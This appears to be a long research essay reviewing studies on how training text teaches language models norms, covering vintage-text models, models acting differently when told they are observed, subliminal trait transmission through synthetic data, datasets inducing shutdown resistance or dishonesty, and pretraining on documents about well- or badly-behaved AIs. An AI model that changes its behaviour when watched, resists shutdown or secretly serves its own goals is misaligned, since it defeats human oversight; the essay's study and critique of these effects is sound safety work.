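In 1910, people usually had to persuade an editor to reach the public, but by 2012 they only needed a forum account. Yakura and colleagues note that old collections over-represent educated people with connections to institutions and contain less everyday speech. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the characters Talkie adopts by default include a "Gentleman" and a "Compositor", a worker who set type for printers. It suggests that recovering the voices of women and others excluded from print will take extra effort. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces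 a test of how well models represent the past, also warns that the written record is a biased sample of how people behaved.

On the wallet question, then, Talkie probably learned from many sermons and newspaper reports about honesty and few private admissions of keeping the cash. If it turned out to be stricter than its twin, the reason could be that people were stricter before 1931, or that editors rarely printed the equivalent of a confession forum. Neither model's training text was written with a machine in mind, but the pre-1931 writers had to get past editors. The gap between what people printed and what they did adds to the reporting bias that affects all text.

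Scanning errors make this worse, because software had to convert every old page from an image into text, and older software often garbles the text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human-typed copies. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A model that learns less from each page may also be worse at telling a sermon from a satire of one. It would then weight the two settings wrongly, and its answers could differ from its twin's even if the authors' values were identical.

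The chat version of Talkie is an even less reliable guide. Levine and colleagues wanted to avoid modern examples of chatbot answers, so they made their own from old reference works, including etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. An etiquette writer had no language model in mind, but she was trying to teach norms. She described how a guest should behave at dinner, presumably because many guests didn't behave that way. A model fine-tuned on her book therefore learns idealized behavior.

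Levine and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well Talkie followed instructions, and trained Talkie toward the answers Claude preferred. Talkie's average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Next, they trained it further on selected conversations with another Claude model. They acknowledge that this made its behavior less true to its period. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the numbered lists common on the modern web. The researchers hope eventually to use models trained on old text as judges instead.

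The moral verdicts in *Time Machine Experiments* may have the same problem. One passage says the historical model had no instruction tuning, and another says the researchers used the instruction-tuned version. Readers therefore can't be sure how much of Talkie's approval of spanking came from the 260 billion tokens and how much from a few manuals on good behavior.

Using the base versions of both twins would avoid the manuals and the modern judge, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of authors knowing about machine learning, because most of the modern authors probably weren't thinking about it either. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted how often phrases typical of chatbots occur in several sets of training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a widely used collection of text. In a newer collection, Dolma, it appears about once in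 every 3.6 billion tokens. The phrase is thousands of times more frequent in data for fine-tuning chatbots.

FineWeb is a different collection, and a writer can have a machine audience in mind without using that phrase. Still, the counts suggest that web collections contain little text that sounds like a chatbot. Talkie and its twin learned mostly from text whose writers did not expect a model to learn from it, Talkie from text published before 1931 and its twin from text of the web age. Comparing the two models would be a good way to study how norms in published text have changed, but a poor way to study how authors write differently when they know that a model will learn from them.

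### Telling a model that someone is watching

Unwitting records contain many descriptions of people behaving better when someone is watching, as Goffman's housewives and the hospital staff did. A model that predicts such text well should predict different behavior when the prompt mentions an observer. The model might also behave differently itself when told it is being observed, especially if a chatbot's assistant is roughly a character assembled from human writing, as Marks and colleagues propose.

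*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) looked for this habit in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each session, four copies of the model spent ten rounds debating whether AI is conscious. The researchers ran 20 sessions in each of five conditions, varying only what they told the model about observers in the opening instructions.

They measured word variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, then calculated how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds. They also measured message length.

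| What the instructions told the model | Average rise in word variety | Average message length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating the session | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| The same, without mentioning a university | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is observing, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the audience, but nobody is observing or evaluating | 17.7% | 1,239 |

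Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that the model adapts to being observed, much as people do. Their results offer limited support for this. Word variety differed significantly across the five conditions overall, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the conditions in the first and last rows differed significantly from each other. Word variety rose 4.3 percentage points more with researchers observing than with no observation, a difference that could be due to chance.

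The clearest result is that the model wrote longer messages, though only by about 3%, for an audience that wasn't evaluating it. Message length varied so little between sessions that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Short texts repeat fewer words, so the ratio used to measure variety tends to rise when messages get shorter. If the model wrote less in the last round than in the first, some of the increase would reflect length rather than a richer vocabulary.

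Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report that a second run replicated the results. But the two runs' averages differed by at most half a percentage point in all four repeated conditions. Given how much individual sessions varied, one would expect independent runs to typically differ by one or two points, so the second run may not be a fully independent check.

It's also unclear what the model read in the AI auditor condition. According to the description of the method, the instructions replaced human observers with an automated one. Elsewhere, the paper calls this the "paraphrase" condition and describes it as a reworded version of an unobserved session. The claim that the model reacts less to AI observers than to human ones depends on which description is right.

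Every condition mentioned observers in some way. A person who doesn't know she is being recorded isn't thinking about observers, whereas a statement that nobody is watching brings them up. In stories, a character who is told that he is completely alone often turns out not to be. A debate whose instructions didn't mention observers would be a closer match for unwitting behavior.

Even a large, reliable difference wouldn't show that the model had learned the habit from human writing. Suppose the judges in preference training like tidy, formal answers, and the prompts often sound like tests. A word such as "evaluated" could then become a cue for tidy, formal answers, even if no person in the training text had ever behaved differently in front of an audience. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo name training on human feedback as a possible cause, and add that formal language and talk of evaluation may simply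 occur together in ordinary text.

Their own examples fit the training explanation rather well. They quote an observed session in which the model organized its argument into a numbered list with bold labels, and an unobserved one in which it wrote ordinary prose. Such lists are common in chatbot answers, and people don't generally start speaking in them when they know they are being observed.

Base models could help separate the two explanations, because nobody has rewarded them for pleasing a judge. Researchers could give Talkie's base version the beginning of a story about a shop clerk who finds a customer's purse while the clerk's employer is either in the room or away. If the clerk returned the purse more often with the employer there, the model would have learned the pattern from people who wrote before computers existed. That would show that the model can predict how people respond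 to an observer, but not that a chatbot built from it would respond the same way. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test on the chatbot after each stage of training, with the chatbot making the choice itself.

They would also need to measure something closer to a norm than word variety is, preferably a rule that people widely accept but often neglect, like hand hygiene in hospitals. A comparable rule for a chatbot might be to check a source before citing it, a step it could easily skip when nobody seemed likely to notice.

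## What norms do models learn from text made to train them?

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further on text made for that purpose. This text consists of demonstrations and ratings from paid workers and, increasingly, answers that another model wrote. Besides changing a model's conversational style, the training tends to change the opinions it expresses, sometimes in ways that nobody intended.

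### The same model before and after

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) gave language models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberals with higher incomes and more education. The paper connected this shift to the contractors who had worked on InstructGPT, most of whom were young graduates. But the contractors also followed OpenAI's guidelines, so the resemblance doesn't show that the models learned the contractors' personal views.

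The models in that study are long out of date. *Emulate or Estimate?* repeated the comparison in 2026 with three open base models and the chatbots built from them, using 59 survey questions about economics. The base models continued an interview in the role of a participant, while the researchers told the chatbots to play a participant. Another model then sorted each answer into one of the survey's four options.

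The researchers scored each model by how far its answers would have to move along the four-point scale to match the real survey. For the largest pair, this distance was 0.44 for the base model and 0.64 for the chatbot. Treating all four options as equally popular for every question would have given 0.58, a closer match than the chatbot's.

When the researchers asked directly what share of people would choose each option, the chatbots were generally more accurate than the base models. But the chatbots' own answers were too alike to reflect how much people disagree. By one measure of shared word pairs, their answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' were, even though the researchers had increased the randomness of the chatbots' output. The chatbots also roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank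 them to about 70% of their real size.

The same thing happens with choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each response. Base models predicted responses better than the models built from them in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but in Alibaba's Qwen models it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in a recent one. Greater certainty can't be the only reason, because a model that had only become more certain would guess right just as often, and these models guessed right less often.

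Further training doesn't have to make a model less like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on the recorded choices of experiment participants. It predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did, even on tasks it hadn't seen. The participants knew that researchers were recording them, but presumably few were trying to teach a machine. So the kind of data matters, though most of these experiments tested skills such as word recognition and reasoning, not honesty or generosity.

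None of these comparisons can show which kind of training data changed the model, because developers usually train a chatbot on a mix of demonstrations, ratings and model-written answers.

### Two datasets and two views of immigration

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separated some of the factors by training their own models. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and wrote 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the subject, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100 answers.

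The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of two popular datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, or Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which a model wrote both the tasks and the answers. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That increase was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

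The experiment only partly contrasts organic with synthetic data. People wrote WildChat's prompts, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, which fine-tuning trains a model to produce. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the models became neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. The models therefore learned another model's norms from both datasets, and the experiment had no group fine-tuned on human answers.

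The datasets' contents fit this explanation. Bhatia and colleagues estimated that 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. They relate Alpaca's high share of supportive examples to a known tendency of synthetic data to be too agreeable. If so, the model may not have learned a view of immigration at all. It may write favorably about whatever the prompt mentions, which would count as supportive when the prompt is about immigrants.

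Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions. A developer who picked WildChat for its realistic requests would also have made the model less willing to take a position, perhaps without noticing.

Bhatia and colleagues then gave the models preference training on two widely used sets of human and machine judgments, and concluded that it rarely changed the values learned in fine-tuning. This slightly overstates their results, because on immigration one of the three algorithms they tried raised supportive answers by 0.18, slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had.

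Still, they found a good reason for the effect to be weak. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took the same position and differed in things like length and tone. If two answers about immigration are both neutral, a rater who chooses the more polite one can't teach the model what position to take.

To test this, the researchers had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and labeled the supportive one as better. Training on the same labels raised supportive answers about immigration by 0.53 with an algorithm called DPO and by 0.15 with another called SimPO. It did not raise them with a third, PPO, which penalizes a model for departing from where it started. What a model learns from raters therefore also depends on the algorithm, and raters normally don't know which one the company will use.

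### Owls in the numbers

Synthetic data can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers never mentioned them. The same method could transmit misaligned behavior, usually meaning behavior that a model's developers or users don't want.

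We wouldn't expect a person's list of numbers to have this effect. According to Cloud and colleagues, it happens only when the teacher and student share the same base model, which suggests that the numbers contain quirks that only a very similar model responds to. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits were simple ones, such as favorite animals.

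The effect looks fragile in a newer study, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026). They examined LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small addition to it. Traits passed best when this addition was intermediate in size, and the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model in the ordinary way.

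How much a student model picked up its teacher's preference also depended on the wording around the numbers. In one test, a Qwen student was trained on examples from a teacher that favored wolves, and every example began with Qwen's standard opening instruction. When asked about animals after the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without the instruction, it mentioned them in about 13%.

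Nief and colleagues could only test open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works. For now, developers who train a model on synthetic data from a closely related model have some reason to worry about hidden traits, but probably more to worry about visible ones. For example, a thousand answers that all decline to take a side will teach a model neutrality, whatever base model the teacher was built on.

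### Training sets that teach something else

Visible text can also teach norms that its makers didn't intend. Earlier researchers fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Other researchers fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it behaved as if it were in the 19th century. The mixture account helps explain the bird result, since old names suggest an old setting.

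Only a few dozen such cases were known until Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a system to search for more. It looked for ordinary-looking training sets that would produce any of eight chosen behaviors, including resisting shutdown and becoming distressed when criticized. It found 6,575 sets, each with about 150 prompts and answers. One consisted of everyday questions with no obvious connection to distress, but a model trained on it apologized repeatedly to angry users.

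Machine-learning researchers who read some of these datasets could hardly predict how a model trained on them would behave. In 63% of trials, they correctly named a behavior that the dataset produced, compared with 50% for random guessing and 86% for GPT-5.6.

Guessing was easy because most of the datasets produced more than one of the eight behaviors. Ye and colleagues had aimed each dataset at a single behavior, so most also taught the model something unintended. But we can't infer from this how often normal training sets have side effects, because the search kept only datasets that produced a strange behavior.

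Some of the extra behaviors may also be less sinister than they sound. Two-thirds of the 64 datasets in the human study made a model more likely to resist shutdown. Ye and colleagues think this is because the original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a refusal, and fine-tuning made it more willing to engage. The change doesn't necessarily mean that the model acquired a wish to survive.

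The datasets were tiny, the researchers trained on them with LoRA, and some of the effects didn't recur when they repeated the training. However, 72% of the datasets also worked on all five other models the researchers tried, so the effects aren't just quirks of one model. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from commercial practice, in which Anthropic found that a dataset about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

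### Rewriting a text and inventing one

Developers can make synthetic text by having a model rephrase something a person wrote or write something new. Rephrasing probably preserves more of the person's norms. For example, a forum member might tell a man who has a stranger's wallet, "Give it back, you thief." A model that rephrased this politely would keep her judgment that he should return it but lose her view of how harshly one may speak to a thief. A model asked to invent a forum thread would supply the judgment itself and decide how many of the posters had kept the money, so the thread would not be evidence of how many people admit to that.

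Text invented by a chatbot is likely to be less varied than text written by people. *Emulate or Estimate?* measured models' answers to survey questions, not training data, but a developer who collected such answers would get a narrower range of opinion than from a survey of real people. Rephrasing people's writing should preserve more variety, since each text starts from a different person's words.

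Rephrasing still carries risks. Ye and colleagues found some of their datasets with a program that rewrote the answers in real training data, and others with a program that generated whole datasets from a short description. Both programs regularly produced natural-looking datasets with hard-to-predict side effects. They were given different amounts of computation, and the researchers didn't try to compare them fairly, so it is unclear which is riskier.

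Comparisons between kinds of synthetic text are easy to get wrong. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared documents about compassion for animals with questions and answers on the same theme. Fine-tuning teaches only the answers, which were short, so the model trained on them learned from about 190,000 relevant tokens, while the model trained on the documents learned from 5.1 million. If the documents worked better, the reason could be that they contained 27 times as much relevant text.

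### Filling the web with well-behaved AIs

Bloggers who write for future models hope to influence pretraining, not fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether this can work. It examines whether a model behaves worse because its pretraining data includes so much text about badly behaved AIs, from science fiction to research on AI risk.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters, and described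 AIs in difficult situations, such as designing their own successors. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents, often after considering the alternative, and badly in the other's.

Each test question offered two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI could make its successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Each model answered as an AI assistant. The researchers then gave all the models the same fine-tuning and preference training and tested them again.

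| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Very little | 31% | 31% |
| Negative documents added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Negative documents added in the last tenth | 67% | 45% |
| Negative documents added at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Positive documents added throughout | 9% | 13% |
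| Positive documents added in the last tenth | 6% | 24% |
| Positive documents added at the very end | 1% | 15% |

The positive documents had by far the largest benefit, and much of it lasted. They helped more than removing text about AI did, perhaps because a model trained on almost no text about AI has learned little about how an assistant should behave.

The researchers had generated about 2,800 positive documents for each of these questions, so the models could have memorized the answers. But they also wrote 1,503 questions from textbooks and made no documents for them. On the textbook questions, the positive documents reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the negative ones made no difference. The model had therefore learned something general about how AIs behave in such situations, though these questions had the same format as the others and concerned similar dangers.

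The training also had fairly narrow effects. On a personality test, the positive documents lowered scores for traits such as manipulativeness but hardly affected broader ones such as agreeableness. They didn't protect the model from becoming misaligned when the researchers later trained it on narrow bad examples. The researchers didn't ask the models about everyday honesty, such as returning a lost wallet. Choosing the right option in a question about an AI seizing power is very different from being honest in ordinary conversation, and a model this small can't carry out the actions it chooses.

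The experiment is better evidence about the effects of the quantity and subject of text than about the effects of who wrote it. Models generated the synthetic documents for researchers who wanted to influence another model. The filtered model comes closer to testing the effect of human writing, most of which was presumably meant for people. Ordinary text about AI seems to have raised misaligned choices from 31% to 45%. However, the filter removed a lot of harmless text too, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.

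### Why did reading about bad AIs help?

As a base model, the model that read negative documents throughout made the most misaligned choices of the four main models. After later training, it made fewer than the model that had read ordinary text (27% compared with 35%). This would be odd if models simply became what they read about, because it should then have stayed the worst.

Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear concept of bad behavior is easier to train away from it, just as a child who knows what cheating is can understand an instruction not to cheat. But models trained on the negative documents late must also have had a clear concept of bad behavior, and they ended up worse than the ordinary model. For the explanation to hold, early exposure would have to help and late exposure not, and the researchers say they lack a clear account of why.

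Position bias could explain some of the eight-point gap. The two options were shown in both orders, so a model that always picked the one listed first would score exactly 50%. The ordinary model had the strongest bias toward one position, which would have pushed its score up toward 50%. To explain the whole gap, position would have to determine about a third of its answers, which seems like a lot.

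The researchers also trained each model only once, and the model with negative documents throughout came from a separate training run from the start. The models that received documents late began from the same pretrained model as the ordinary one, so they are the fairer comparison. Among these, negative documents made the finished model worse and positive documents made it better, as the simple account predicts. I would give these results more weight than the one that goes the other way.

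*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reached a different conclusion about when the documents need to be added. It put desired values into the training text from the beginning and found that adding them only at a late stage had little effect. The base model with the extra text scored only 2.8 points better on misalignment than one without it, but the gap grew to 18.2 points after fine-tuning designed to attach the values to the assistant. In Tice and colleagues' study, the gap between the positive and ordinary models shrank from 36 points to 22 after later training. Later training can evidently strengthen or weaken the effect of what a model has read, so testing the base model alone isn't enough.

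### Is one essay a drop in the ocean?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that an individual author can have this kind of influence. Even if companies let a model's training data settle its views on religion, he argues, one essay would barely shift the average, and a sufficiently intelligent AI that reasoned through the question itself wouldn't need the essay. A writer would matter only if AIs formed their views in some way between these two, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would imply that.

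There is evidence for his point about volume. The smallest set of short documents that Tice and colleagues added came to about 500 million tokens, or roughly 250,000 essays of 2,000 tokens each. Writing that many at one a day would take almost 700 years. Less text might have been enough, since most of the effect appeared early in the stage where the researchers added the documents, but nobody has shown that a single essay changes anything. A propaganda network that publishes millions of articles a year could produce text on this scale. Commercial models learn from far more text, however, and it is an open question whether changing them would take more documents.

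The added documents probably worked because they described exactly the kind of decision in the test, which most web pages about AI don't. They were about 1% of the text, and the filter had flagged about 9% of the ordinary web as related to AI. If the model had simply averaged every mention of AI, the new documents could not have cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. An author therefore has a better chance of influencing a model on a subject that few people have written about than on a widely covered one such as God.

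Alexander mentions publishing 5,000 related novels, which he calls the "Silverbook strategy," as one way around the problem of volume. Tice and colleagues tried something very similar with 5,219 out-of-copyright stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, which they had rewritten to include a friendly, steadfast AI. These stories, about 880 million tokens in total, worked much worse than the short documents, as did a set of 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name.

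This is also the closest thing to a direct comparison of rewritten human text with newly generated text, but the two differed in nearly every other way. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and Huck's companion never has to decide whether to let its developers shut it down. For influencing a model's norms, the result favors plain descriptions of what an AI should do in a particular situation, and why, over stories with an admirable robot in the background.

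Alexander's other possibility, that a reasoning AI would find the essay redundant, applies better to arguments than to testimony. A model might work out on its own every argument for returning a wallet. But if a stranger returned a woman's wallet with her photographs still inside and $80 missing, even a more intelligent model couldn't work out how she felt, or whether she was angrier about the money than grateful for the photographs, unless she wrote it down.
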